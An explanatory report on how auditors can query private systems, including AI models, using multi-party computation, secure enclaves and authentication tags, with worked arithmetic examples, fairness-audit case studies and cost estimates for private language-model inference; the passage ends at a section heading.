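# Auditing Private Systems with Multi-Party Computation and Secure Enclaves

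## What is an audit by private query, and what must it guarantee?

In an audit by private query, an outsider receives the answer to an agreed question about a private system and nothing else. The outsider, called the auditor, may be a regulator, a research institute or a commercial testing firm. The audited party is the organisation that owns the system and whose claims the auditor is checking. The query is a precisely specified computation on private inputs, such as calculating the share of harmful replies that a chatbot gives to a fixed set of prompts.

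Audits by private query rely mainly on two technologies. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their data without showing that data to each other. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. These are often used with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

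Such tools are needed because both sides have secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the secrets of a company that owns a commercial AI model. The most important are the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars by the paper's account, and a thief could use the weights without the developer's safeguards. The company also has reasons to hide its training data, the model's design and the details of its safety measures, since describing a safeguard helps people get around it.

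The auditor's main secret is its test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it covered. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

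Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict formally. Let *P* be the set of things a party wants to keep private and *R* the set of things it requires from the other side, with the subscript *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when *P<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>E</sub>* and *P<sub>E</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>M</sub>* are both non-empty, meaning that each side hides something the other needs. The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling secrets carefully. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this exposes the evaluator's questions. A test that protects both sides is called a double-blind evaluation. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) used the term in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, which announced Google DeepMind's trial of one.

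Bucknall and colleagues answer two objections to giving evaluators this privacy. The first is that if tests are secret, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. They propose that an accreditation body could vet evaluators instead. The second is that the owner knows its model best and could help. After the evaluation group ARC (now METR) tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have made the test more effective had they known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that owners can give evaluators more access and information without seeing the tests, and that independence justifies some duplicated effort. This reply is persuasive only where owners share that information, which they currently seldom do.

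### What the older arrangements expose

Most outside testing of AI models runs through an API (application programming interface), which lets the auditor send prompts to the owner's servers and read the replies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators had only this "black-box" access as of December 2025. It keeps the weights safe, but the test questions reach the owner's machines in plain text. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. Bucknall and colleagues report that, for this reason, the makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

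Black-box access also limits what the auditor can find out. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs will reveal a fault, and can easily miss a hidden trigger. Such an auditor also cannot retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box testing, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper, Kolt and colleagues' view that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access.

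Confidentiality agreements add a penalty for leaks. Casper and colleagues are fairly hopeful about them, because financial auditors already handle sensitive records under non-disclosure clauses and common professional standards. They think similar rules could make an auditor about as likely to leak as a developer's own employees. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for private audits, is more sceptical. In *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, it argues that it is almost impossible to enforce limits on what people do with information once they have it. The auditor's secrets are even harder to protect by contract, because test questions can slip into a training set by accident, perhaps without anyone noticing. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, also list lengthy legal agreements among the reasons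 why outside research on AI systems has been hard to scale.

On-site inspection brings the auditor to the system. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms where auditors could study a model's internals without the weights leaving the building. But the audited party still owns the building and the machines, so the auditor's questions are no safer than with an API. The host may also control the results. At the secure data centres that the US government runs for statistical research, as OpenMined describes them, researchers write their analysis at a guarded computer and leave without the results. An employee reviews the project, runs the code and forwards the output.

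If the owner instead gives the auditor the model's weights, the auditor can keep its questions private by running them on its own computers, but the owner loses control of its most valuable asset. Some evaluators, mostly those with close ties to the developer, receive weights for high-stakes safety tests. However, Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator the unprotected weights of a frontier model to keep a benchmark secret.

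### The trusted third party

Suppose an insurer has decided six claims, and an auditor wants to know whether it favours one group of claimants over another. The insurer knows its decisions (1 for approved, 0 for refused) but not the claimants' groups. A public agency knows the groups but not the decisions. Neither will show its records to anyone.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
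| Decision (held by the insurer) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group (held by the agency) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insurer approved two of the three claims from group 1 and one of the three from group 0. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, so here it is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The auditor needs to know only whether the gap exceeds 0.1, which it does. The auditor does not need the exact gap or the records used to calculate it.

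Now suppose all three could use a perfectly honest intermediary. The insurer and the agency would each hand over their column, and the intermediary would do the arithmetic, tell the auditor "yes", and forget everything else. The insurer and the agency would learn nothing about each other's records.

Real intermediaries rarely fit this description. OpenMined gives the example of an analysis that combines hospital and bank data. An organisation that understands both kinds of data well enough to guard them probably works in health care or banking, and so has its own interests. An intermediary for AI evaluations would also face political resistance, because the model's owner would have to give up some control over the process.

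Cryptographers therefore judge a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary version run by an honest intermediary. The protocol is secure if a cheating participant can achieve nothing in a real run that it could not also have achieved with the intermediary in place. People who know no cryptography can judge a proposed audit by supposing that the intermediary exists and asking whether they would be content with the outcome, because any harm that remains in the imaginary version will also remain in the real one.

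The idea goes back to 1982, when the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked in *Protocols for Secure Computations* how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. In his solution, Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, where *i* and *j* are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice publishes a scrambling function that anyone can apply but only she can reverse. Bob picks a large random number *x*, scrambles it to get *k*, and sends Alice the number *k* − *j* + 1. Alice unscrambles this number and the nine that follow it. The *j*-th of the ten is *k*, which unscrambles to *x*, but Alice can't tell which one it is because the others unscramble to random-looking numbers. She divides each result by a prime, chosen so that the remainders are at least 2 apart. She leaves the first *i* remainders unchanged, adds 1 to the rest, and sends Bob the list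 and the prime. If the *j*-th entry matches the remainder of *x*, Alice has at least as much money as Bob; otherwise, Bob is richer. He then tells her the result.

This protocol becomes impractical for large ranges, because the list needs an entry for every possible fortune. But Yao also proved more generally that two parties can privately compute any yes-or-no function of their inputs, with communication proportional to the number of logic gates needed to compute the function. He listed private database queries as one application. Alice learns the answer to her query and nothing else about the data, and the database's owner does not learn what she asked. If Alice is an auditor and the owner is the audited party, this is already an audit by private query with secrets on both sides.

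*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) places such protocols within a wider aim, which it calls structured transparency. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. One of the paper's everyday examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

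They say three problems make this hard to achieve by ordinary means. The copy problem is that people who share information lose control over its use. The bundling problem is that one fact is hard to prove without revealing others. For example, a driver's licence that proves its holder's age also shows the holder's address. The recursive oversight problem is that if an overseer is appointed to see everything on others' behalf, someone must then watch the overseer. In one of their proposed uses, which is close to the insurer example, outside auditors would test a bank's credit-scoring algorithm for fairness while the algorithm stayed secret. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, later applied the framework to AI and stressed that it would let small organisations audit information they have no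 access to.

### Four requirements

An audit by private query must meet four separate requirements, which correspond to four of the five components of structured transparency. The fifth, flow governance, concerns who decides which queries may run.

Input privacy means that the computation reveals nothing about the inputs beyond its output. In the example, the insurer must not learn any claimant's group, the agency must not learn any decision, and the auditor must learn neither. Correct computation means that the auditor's answer is the result of the agreed query on the inputs the parties supplied. Multi-party computation provides both guarantees directly through cryptography, for instance by splitting each value into random-looking pieces, and secure enclaves provide them directly through hardware that the parties must trust.

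The strength of either guarantee depends on how badly the parties may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. For example, a semi-honest insurer would run the agreed software and then search its logs for hints about the claimants' groups. A malicious party may deviate in any way, including quitting halfway or sending false messages to turn the "yes" into a "no". The millionaires' protocol described above is safe only against semi-honest behaviour, since Bob can lie to Alice at the end, and Yao gave further methods to counter such cheating. The semi-honest assumption may be reasonable between two hospitals that both want an accurate statistic and fear only leaks, but it is a weak basis for an audit, which is meant to avoid relying on the audited party's word.

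Output privacy means that the answer does not reveal too much about the inputs. Suppose group 1 had only one member and the auditor asked for that group's approval rate. The answer would be that person's decision, however well the protocol had hidden the records. Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. With three claimants in each group, the gap can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so anyone who knew the group sizes could have inferred from a "no" that the insurer had approved equally many claims from each. The perfect intermediary would have leaked the same fact. Protection has to come from the choice of query or from random noise in the answer.

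Input authenticity means that the data and the model that enter the computation are the real and complete ones. The honest intermediary also cannot guarantee this, because it has to work with whatever it receives. Yao already noted that no protocol can stop a participant from acting as if it held a different value; at best, a protocol can make this the only way to cheat. The insurer could still cheat this way by entering six approvals, without knowing anyone's group. Both approval rates would then be 1, the gap would be 0, and the auditor would receive a correctly computed "no". Digital signatures can tie a record to the organisation that vouches for it, but they don't prevent an insurer from signing a false record.

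## How can an auditor and a company compute an answer without showing each other their data?

Multi-party computation replaces the honest intermediary with calculations on scrambled numbers. In the insurer example, the insurer and the agency split every decision and every group label into two random-looking pieces, called secret shares. Each organisation keeps one share of each and calculates with its own shares. Both end up with shares of the answer, which they send to the auditor to combine.

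### Splitting a number into shares

In the simplest method, additive secret sharing, the parties agree on a modulus, here 101, and keep only the remainder after dividing by it, so 102 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 100. The insurer approved claim 1, so its secret is 1. It draws a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 62, and sends it to the agency. It keeps 1 − 62 = −61, which is 40 modulo 101. The two shares add up to 102, which is 1 modulo 101. The agency does the same with the claimant's group, which is also 1, sending the insurer a random 75 and keeping 27.

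The insurer learns nothing about the group from the number 75. The agency's own share is 27 if the group is 1 and 26 if the group is 0, and the agency was equally likely to draw 75 in either case. More computing power would not help the insurer, because the agency's share is on a machine the insurer cannot read.

The scheme depends on taking remainders. If the agency instead hid the group by adding a random number from 0 to 100 in ordinary arithmetic, a total of 101 would reveal the group, since only 1 + 100 produces it.

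The parties can add secrets without sending any messages. Suppose the decision on claim 2 is also 1, with the insurer holding 13 and the agency 89 as shares. The insurer adds its shares of the two decisions, 40 and 13, to get 53. The agency adds 62 and 89 to get 151, which is 50 modulo 101. Together, 53 and 50 make 103, which reduces to 2, the number of approvals so far. The parties can also multiply a secret by a number they both know without sending messages, because each can multiply its own share.

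Sums alone are enough to calculate some useful statistics, including average pay. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, whose member employers pledge to examine their pay gaps, was an early public user of multi-party computation. Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) describes how employers enter payroll data on a platform that splits the figures into pieces and masks them with random numbers. The council's 2016 report covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees, according to its *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. The report found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, as Brown wrote at the time in *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. By the 2021 report, 134 companies were taking part. Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for its own wage data, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will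 Help Massachusetts*.

The Boston computation shows that companies without cryptographers on staff can take part in such a protocol. But it was easier than an audit. The employers had volunteered, and the result described the whole region, so no employer had much to gain by cheating.

### Multiplying two secrets

To count the claimants in group 1 whom the insurer approved, the parties must multiply each decision by the matching group label and add up the products. The product for claim 1 is (40 + 62) × (75 + 27), which includes the terms 40 × 27 and 62 × 75. Neither party can compute these two terms alone, because the insurer holds one factor of each and the agency holds the other.

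The cryptographer Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. Before the audit, the parties obtain shares of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* and *b* are random and *c* is their product. Neither party knows any of the three values. Suppose *a* is 17 and *b* is 23. Then *c* is 88, because 17 × 23 = 391, which is 88 modulo 101. Multiplying the decision *x* by the group label *y* then takes two steps.

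1. Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. The parties send each other the results and add them up. Both now know the differences *d* = *x* − *a* = 1 − 17 = 85 and *e* = *y* − *b* = 1 − 23 = 79.
2. Since *x* = *d* + *a* and *y* = *e* + *b*, the product *xy* equals *de* + *db* + *ea* + *c*. Both parties know *d* and *e*, so each can work out its share of this expression alone. One of them, here the insurer, also adds *de*.

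In the example, the expression is 85 × 79 + 85 × 23 + 79 × 17 + 88 = 6,715 + 1,955 + 1,343 + 88 = 10,101. That equals 100 × 101 + 1, so the remainder after dividing by 101 is 1, which matches 1 × 1. No single party computes this whole sum. The table shows the numbers each side handles.

| | Insurer's share | Agency's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision *x* | 40 | 62 | 1 |
| Group *y* | 75 | 27 | 1 |
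| *a* | 90 | 28 | 17 |
| *b* | 50 | 74 | 23 |
| *c* | 30 | 58 | 88 |
| *d* = *x* − *a* (both learn the total) | 51 | 34 | 85 |
| *e* = *y* − *b* (both learn the total) | 25 | 54 | 79 |
| Product *xy* | 26 | 76 | 1 |

Revealing the two differences is safe because *a* and *b* are random. The insurer sees that *e* is 79, which fits both group 1 with *b* = 23 and group 0 with *b* = 22. The insurer knows its own decision, so it can work out that *a* is 17, but this does no harm because only *b* hides the group label.

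The parties must use each triple only once. If the same *b* masked the labels of claims 1 and 2, the insurer would see 79 twice and know that the two claimants belonged to the same group.

The triples can come from a dealer, who hands out the shares and never receives the data. The dealer must not see the differences, because the dealer knows *a* and could add it to *d* to find *x*. Without a dealer, the two parties can produce triples together using slower cryptography. Either way, the triples can be made before the audit because they do not depend on the data.

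### From six products to one bit

The insurer and the agency repeat the multiplication for all six claims. The products are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Each party adds its shares of the products, which gives the two parties shares of 2, the number of approvals in group 1. They add their shares of the decisions in the same way to get shares of 3, the total number of approvals. They then subtract the group 1 shares from the total shares to get shares of 1, the number of approvals in group 0, without either party seeing any of these counts.

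Suppose the agency has published that each group has three people. The demographic parity gap exceeds 0.1 if ten times the difference between the two approval counts is more than 3. In the example, that product is 10, so the gap exceeds 0.1. If the group sizes were also secret, the parties could still avoid division by testing whether 10 × |*A*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>0</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub>| is more than *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>0</sub>, where *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>0</sub> are the approval counts and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> are the group sizes. In the example, 30 is more than 9. This test needs a larger modulus, because −90 and 11 are the same number modulo 101. Practical systems often use 2<sup>64</sup>.

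A comparison takes more work than a multiplication, because the size of a share doesn't reveal the size of the secret. One common method converts the shared number into shares of its binary digits, which the parties then process with logic gates. The "exclusive or" of two bits is addition modulo 2 and needs no triple, while "and" is multiplication and uses one up. After the last gate, the insurer holds one random-looking bit and the agency another. They send these to the auditor, who adds them modulo 2 and gets 1, meaning "yes". If the parties had revealed the counts instead, the auditor would have learned the exact gap.

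Garbled circuits are an older way to compute such an answer, dating back to Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s. One party, the garbler, writes the whole computation as a circuit of logic gates. It gives every wire in the circuit two random labels, one for 0 and the other for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under every possible pair of input labels and sends the encrypted tables to the other party, the evaluator. The evaluator also receives one label for each input bit. The garbler sends the labels for its own inputs directly, and the evaluator gets the labels for its inputs through oblivious transfer, a protocol for collecting one of two messages without showing the sender which one. With one label per input wire, the evaluator can decrypt exactly one entry in each table. It works through the circuit without knowing whether the intermediate labels stand for 0 or 1, and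 only the final label translates into a readable answer. This takes only a few rounds of messages however deep the circuit is, but the tables for a large computation are enormous.

### What "learning nothing else" means

Cryptographers use a simulator to make the comparison with an honest intermediary precise. Lecture slides from Stanford University explain that, for semi-honest parties, the simulator is a program that receives only one party's input and output. It must produce a fake record of all the messages that party would have received. If no practical test can tell the fake record from a real one, the real messages gave the party no additional information.

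The insurer's side of the multiplication passes this test. The insurer received six numbers: 75 from the agency, its own shares of the triple (90, 50 and 30), and the agency's contributions to the two differences (34 and 54). To the insurer, all six are independent random numbers between 0 and 100, so a simulator without the group label can fake the record by drawing six numbers the same way.

The definition does not cover output privacy, because the simulator receives the output. Many protocols reveal the size of the computation as well as the output. Anyone proving such a protocol secure has to state this leak explicitly and give the simulator the same information.

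### Audits that use secret shares

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents an early software library for fairness audits of this kind. An investigator has sensitive test data, a company has a model, and neither will show the other what it has. Both split their data into shares, which hides the company's model weights and the investigator's records equally well. The protocol first runs the model on the shares to get a hidden prediction for every person in the test data. It then counts the right and wrong predictions in each group, which takes only four multiplications per person and category. Only the investigator receives the final shares and learns the results.

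The two sides can run the protocol between themselves or pass the work to three outside servers. With three servers, each secret is split into three numbers that add up to it, and each server holds two of them. The product of two secrets is then the sum of nine products of these numbers, and for each of the nine, some server holds both factors. The servers therefore don't need Beaver's triples, which makes the audit much faster. However, this setup also assumes that at most one server is dishonest, because any two could pool their numbers and reconstruct every secret.

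PrivFair's tests used a tiny credit-scoring model and a small image-recognition model. The protocol calculated the rate of favourable credit decisions in each group and compared the image model's error rates between men and women.

| Audit | Who computes | Time, semi-honest parties | Time, malicious parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring: 47 parameters, 200 records | Two parties | 3.3 seconds | 239 seconds |
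| Credit scoring: 47 parameters, 200 records | Three servers | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Emotion recognition: 1.48 million parameters, 56 images | Two parties | 5,866 seconds | 42,745 seconds |
| Emotion recognition: 1.48 million parameters, 56 images | Three servers | 30 seconds | 199 seconds |

The slowest audit took almost twelve hours for 56 images, an average of eight for each of the seven emotions the model had to recognise. Pentyala and colleagues argue that auditors can usually wait longer for results than users of a live service can, so they can use the strictest security setting. This argument is reasonable for models of this size. The results matched those of an unprotected calculation, but the experiments used public benchmark data, so they provide little evidence about bias in any real product.

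*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a legal problem that hiring companies face in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of hiring software to keep monitoring it after release, which includes checking for discrimination. To check, they need to know applicants' ethnicity, health or religion, but the EU's data protection law by default forbids them to process such data. Consent rarely solves the problem, because people who want a job may not feel free to refuse.

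In the proposed system, applicants give this information to an independent third party, and only after they hear whether they got the job. The third party splits each answer into two shares, sends one to the company, keeps the other and deletes the original. It also creates shares of a dummy value, −1, for everyone who declined to answer, so the company cannot tell who took part. To calculate a group's success rate, the protocol checks whether each hidden value matches that group's code. Each check produces a 1 or 0, also split into shares, which the protocol combines with the hiring outcome the company already has on file. The privacy guarantee assumes that both sides are semi-honest and never pool their shares.

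The job platform InfoJobs, a partner in the project, tried the system on production data covering 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates over six months of 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes on a computing cluster, which is good evidence that the calculation can handle a large employer's data. The trial did not test whether two separate organisations can run the system together, because InfoJobs also acted as the third party. It therefore held both sets of shares, and the applicants gained no actual protection. The trial was also limited to age and gender, which the platform already had and which the law treats less strictly.

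He and colleagues found the fairness measures easier to calculate than to interpret. In their illustration, 39.39% of the candidates for one job are women, which is below the platform's average of 43.30% but above the 35.09% for similar jobs. European law sets no numerical limit beyond which a difference counts as discrimination, so the company could use the figures to flag risks but not as an automatic alarm. The insurer example has the same difficulty, because somebody had to choose the threshold of 0.1.

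The system also depends on applicants agreeing to share their data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 795 responses from a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe. Participants rated features of a monitoring system on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. Anonymised and encrypted data scored 76 on average. The score rose to 86 when the system also divided the data so that no organisation had full access. The type of organisation storing the data made a larger difference: research centres scored 77, non-profit organisations 73 and specialised commercial companies 57.

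When asked to rank seven features, participants put privacy protection first and payment last. But when they had to pick between complete designs, payment influenced their choices most and privacy protection came fourth. Systems that collected more kinds of data even scored higher than those that asked only for demographic details, perhaps because participants thought the extra data would make the monitoring more useful.

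The survey asked about imaginary systems, and nobody had to hand over sensitive data. Actual participation could be lower and, more seriously, uneven. If people who suspect discrimination are less willing to answer, the measured gap will be wrong even if the protocol works correctly. The survey gives some grounds for optimism, since non-white participants were more accepting of basic privacy protection than white participants (80 against 74). One cautious option in the hiring study is to report a range of gaps that covers any answers the missing people might have given, though the range may be too wide to act on.

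### The cost of large language models

The models in these audits were small or stayed outside the protocol. Running a large language model on secret shares takes far more computing resources. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, under cryptographic protection. The largest model run with conventional protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024 and has not grown since. Leading commercial models have more than a trillion parameters. A few systems have handled larger models by making concessions, such as encrypting only part of a 70-billion-parameter model.

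The review also projects how long larger models would take to produce one token (a word or part of a word). It covers four families of methods. Some use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The fastest uses function secret sharing, which splits a function between two parties the way ordinary secret sharing splits a number.

| Method | 7 to 13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
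|---|---|---|---|
| Function secret sharing, two parties and a dealer, excluding preparation | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Secret sharing among three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, two parties | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, average over 32 simultaneous queries | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
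| Homomorphic encryption, single query | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

Without protection, a 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds per token. The projections extend the trend from smaller models and assume no new inventions, so they are reliable only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The rows are also hard to compare because the systems differ in hardware and security assumptions. Das and colleagues found only one pair, out of 1,891 possible pairs of the 62 systems, whose published results could be compared directly.

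At these speeds, short answers are much more practical for an auditor than long ones. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model takes a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one after another, and answers each with a single token. The test would take about 32 hours at 115 seconds per token, or about 96 days at 2.3 hours per token. With 200-token answers, it would take about nine months at the faster rate and more than 50 years at the slower one. More machines could work on different questions at the same time, but the total amount of computation would stay the same.

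Besides calculation time, these methods require large data transfers. The fastest method needs about 1.4 terabytes of prepared keys for one query to a 70-billion-parameter model, and moving them over a fast local network would take around 20 minutes. The methods that rely on exchanging messages transfer between 18 and 58 gigabytes per token during the calculation.

### Why the nonlinear steps dominate

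On an ordinary computer, most of the work of running a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. Secret sharing handles these multiplications fairly well. If the model's weights are public, each party multiplies its own shares by them without sending anything. If the weights are secret too, the parties can use a larger version of Beaver's triple to multiply whole grids in a single exchange of messages.

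Between these multiplications are steps that additions and multiplications can only approximate. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into proportions using exponentials and a division, while GELU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Private systems typically approximate such curves with a few simple formulas, each valid over its own interval. The right formula depends on which interval a number falls into, but learning the interval would tell the parties something about the number. They therefore have to compare the hidden number with the interval boundaries and select the right formula without finding out which one they selected.

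A language model needs many of these comparisons. For an input of 128 tokens, BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters, applies GELU to about 4.7 million numbers. Rounding is slow for a similar reason. Systems store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary places. Each multiplication produces extra places, and removing them from a hidden number also involves comparisons.

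In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) measured how long such steps take and how much time better engineering can save. Their system uses function secret sharing between two servers, each of which first receives a key from a dealer. During the run, the servers reveal the sum of a hidden number and a random mask, and each applies its key to that sum to obtain a share of the function's value. FuseFSS handles each of the simpler nonlinear functions with at most two such operations, one for all the comparisons and one to look up the right formula.

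In Sigma, the earlier system on which FuseFSS builds, nonlinear steps and rounding took 56% of the running time for BERT-base. FuseFSS reduced this share to 42% and cut the total time from 1.61 to 1.15 seconds. One pass of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model over 64 tokens took 8.9 seconds and used 134 gigabytes of keys. The newer 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 model took 10.6 seconds and used 160 gigabytes. The servers cannot reuse these keys for another query, for the same reason that Beaver's triples work only once.

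Some of the remaining overhead comes from secrecy itself. The number of comparisons could reveal information about the mask, so FuseFSS adds dummy comparisons to keep it constant. In a test of one GELU step, this padding raised the time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

The measured times rest on assumptions that suit an audit badly: both servers are semi-honest and do not collude, the model's weights are public, and only the questions are secret. An auditor with enough hardware could download a public model and test it privately without any cryptography. For a company's secret model, the servers would have to share the weights as well, which makes the large multiplications slower. The FuseFSS figures are therefore best read as a lower bound for auditing a private model. Ma and colleagues name protection against stronger adversaries as a next step, which would slow the system further.

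### Running the model in the clear

The audit is much faster if the company runs its model in the usual way and the parties jointly compute only the statistics. In PrivFair's slowest audit, running the model on hidden images took 42,516 of the 42,745 seconds, and calculating the fairness measure took the other 229. The hiring system uses the faster method because the company already knows whom it hired and only the applicants' personal characteristics need protection. This allowed the trial to process almost 1.8 million applications in 46 minutes. *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, a demonstration by the US government technology team xD, similarly lets a model's owner and the holder of personal data calculate the model's performance for each group without exchanging individual records.

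In the insurer example, too, the software made its decisions long before the audit, so the six multiplications would take the same amount of computation whether that software was a simple formula or a model with a trillion parameters.

In return, the auditor has to trust the company about everything that happens before the joint computation. The company could run a different model from the one its customers deal with, leave out unfavorable cases or change the results. Hiding the group labels makes targeted cheating harder because the insurer does not know which refusals to turn into approvals, though it may be able to guess the labels from names or addresses in its own files.

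A company that runs its model on shares also chooses which weights to enter, so it could substitute another model, but it has to choose without seeing the auditor's test cases. If the protocol is also secure against malicious parties, the company cannot adjust individual answers afterwards.

Running the model outside the protected computation takes less computing, but it also exposes the auditor's test questions to the company, as testing through an API does. This does not matter for loan applications or insurance claims, which the company has already processed, but it rules out a confidential test of whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. That test requires running the model inside the protected computation, either on secret shares, with the overhead described above, or in a secure enclave, which is much faster.

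## How does the auditor know that an answer was computed correctly?

A protocol designed for semi-honest parties keeps the inputs secret, but it does not stop a participant from changing the answer. In the insurer audit, the auditor gets the answer by adding one bit from each party modulo 2. If the insurer flips its bit before sending it, the auditor reads "no" instead of "yes". The auditor cannot detect the change, because in an honest run the insurer's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

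The insurer can also interfere earlier. If it adds 1 to its share of the number of approvals in group 0, the hidden count rises from 1 to 2. Both groups then seem to have two approvals, so the gap vanishes.

The parties can detect any change to a shared value by attaching a secret check to each one. If one company holds all the data, it can instead do the calculation alone and give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed steps.

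### Authentication tags

The standard fix for multi-party computation gives every shared value an authentication tag, which is the value multiplied by a secret key. The parties also hold the key and the tags as shares, so neither party knows the key. The best-known protocols of this kind are called SPDZ, after Smart, Pastro, Damgård and Zakarias, who published the method in 2012.

Suppose the insurer and the agency keep the final answer as shares modulo 101 instead of bits, with 1 meaning "yes". If the key is 37, the answer's tag is 37 × 1 = 37.

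| | Insurer's share | Agency's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 58 | 80 | 37 |
| Answer | 33 | 69 | 1 |
| Tag (key × answer) | 70 | 68 | 37 |

Each party sends its three shares privately to the auditor, who adds up each row and checks that the key times the answer equals the tag. Suppose the insurer sends 32 instead of 33 as its share of the answer. The auditor gets 32 + 69 = 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so the answer looks like "no". The tag should then be 37 × 0 = 0, but it is still 37, so the auditor rejects the result.

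To pass the check, the insurer would also have to lower its share of the tag by exactly 37. It knows its own share of the key, but the agency's share could be any number from 0 to 100, so all 101 keys are equally likely and the insurer has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly.

A cheating party generally succeeds with a probability of about one over the size of the field, the set of numbers in which the parties calculate. With a 128-bit prime modulus, that is roughly 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Systems that calculate modulo 2<sup>64</sup>, which is not prime, need a variant with extra digits. Without them, a cheating party could add 2<sup>63</sup> to a value. The correct tag would then change by 0 if the key is even and by 2<sup>63</sup> if it is odd, so the party would guess the new tag correctly half the time.

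The parties can calculate with tagged values and get a tagged result. The tag of a sum is the sum of the tags, because 37 × (*x* + *y*) = 37*x* + 37*y*. For products, the parties use Beaver's triples, which are also tagged. To enter a decision, the insurer uses a random number that only it knows and that both parties already hold as tagged shares. It announces the difference between the decision and the random number, and the parties add this difference to their shares.

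During a multiplication, the parties also reveal masked differences to each other. They must check these without revealing the key, because later checks depend on it. Each party multiplies its share of the key by the revealed number and subtracts its share of the tag. The two results must add up to zero. If the insurer saw the agency's result first, it could send whatever number makes the total zero, so both parties commit to their results before revealing them. Usually they run one check on a random combination of many revealed values, so that they send fewer messages.

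If a check fails, the parties stop, so a cheating insurer can keep the audit from finishing but can't pass off a false answer. In the basic version nobody learns who cheated, so the audit agreement should specify what happens after a failed run. The method also works only if at least one party is honest. If the insurer and the agency colluded, they could combine their shares of the key and forge any answer. An auditor who trusts neither should join the computation and hold a share of the key.

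Protection against malicious parties slowed every audit that Pentyala and colleagues timed, and training would be far more demanding. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) estimated that training an eight-layer image network could require up to 5 petabytes of messages, which would cost $450,000 in cloud data charges. The estimate is rough, and they used it to argue for an alternative based on commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

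### Commitments
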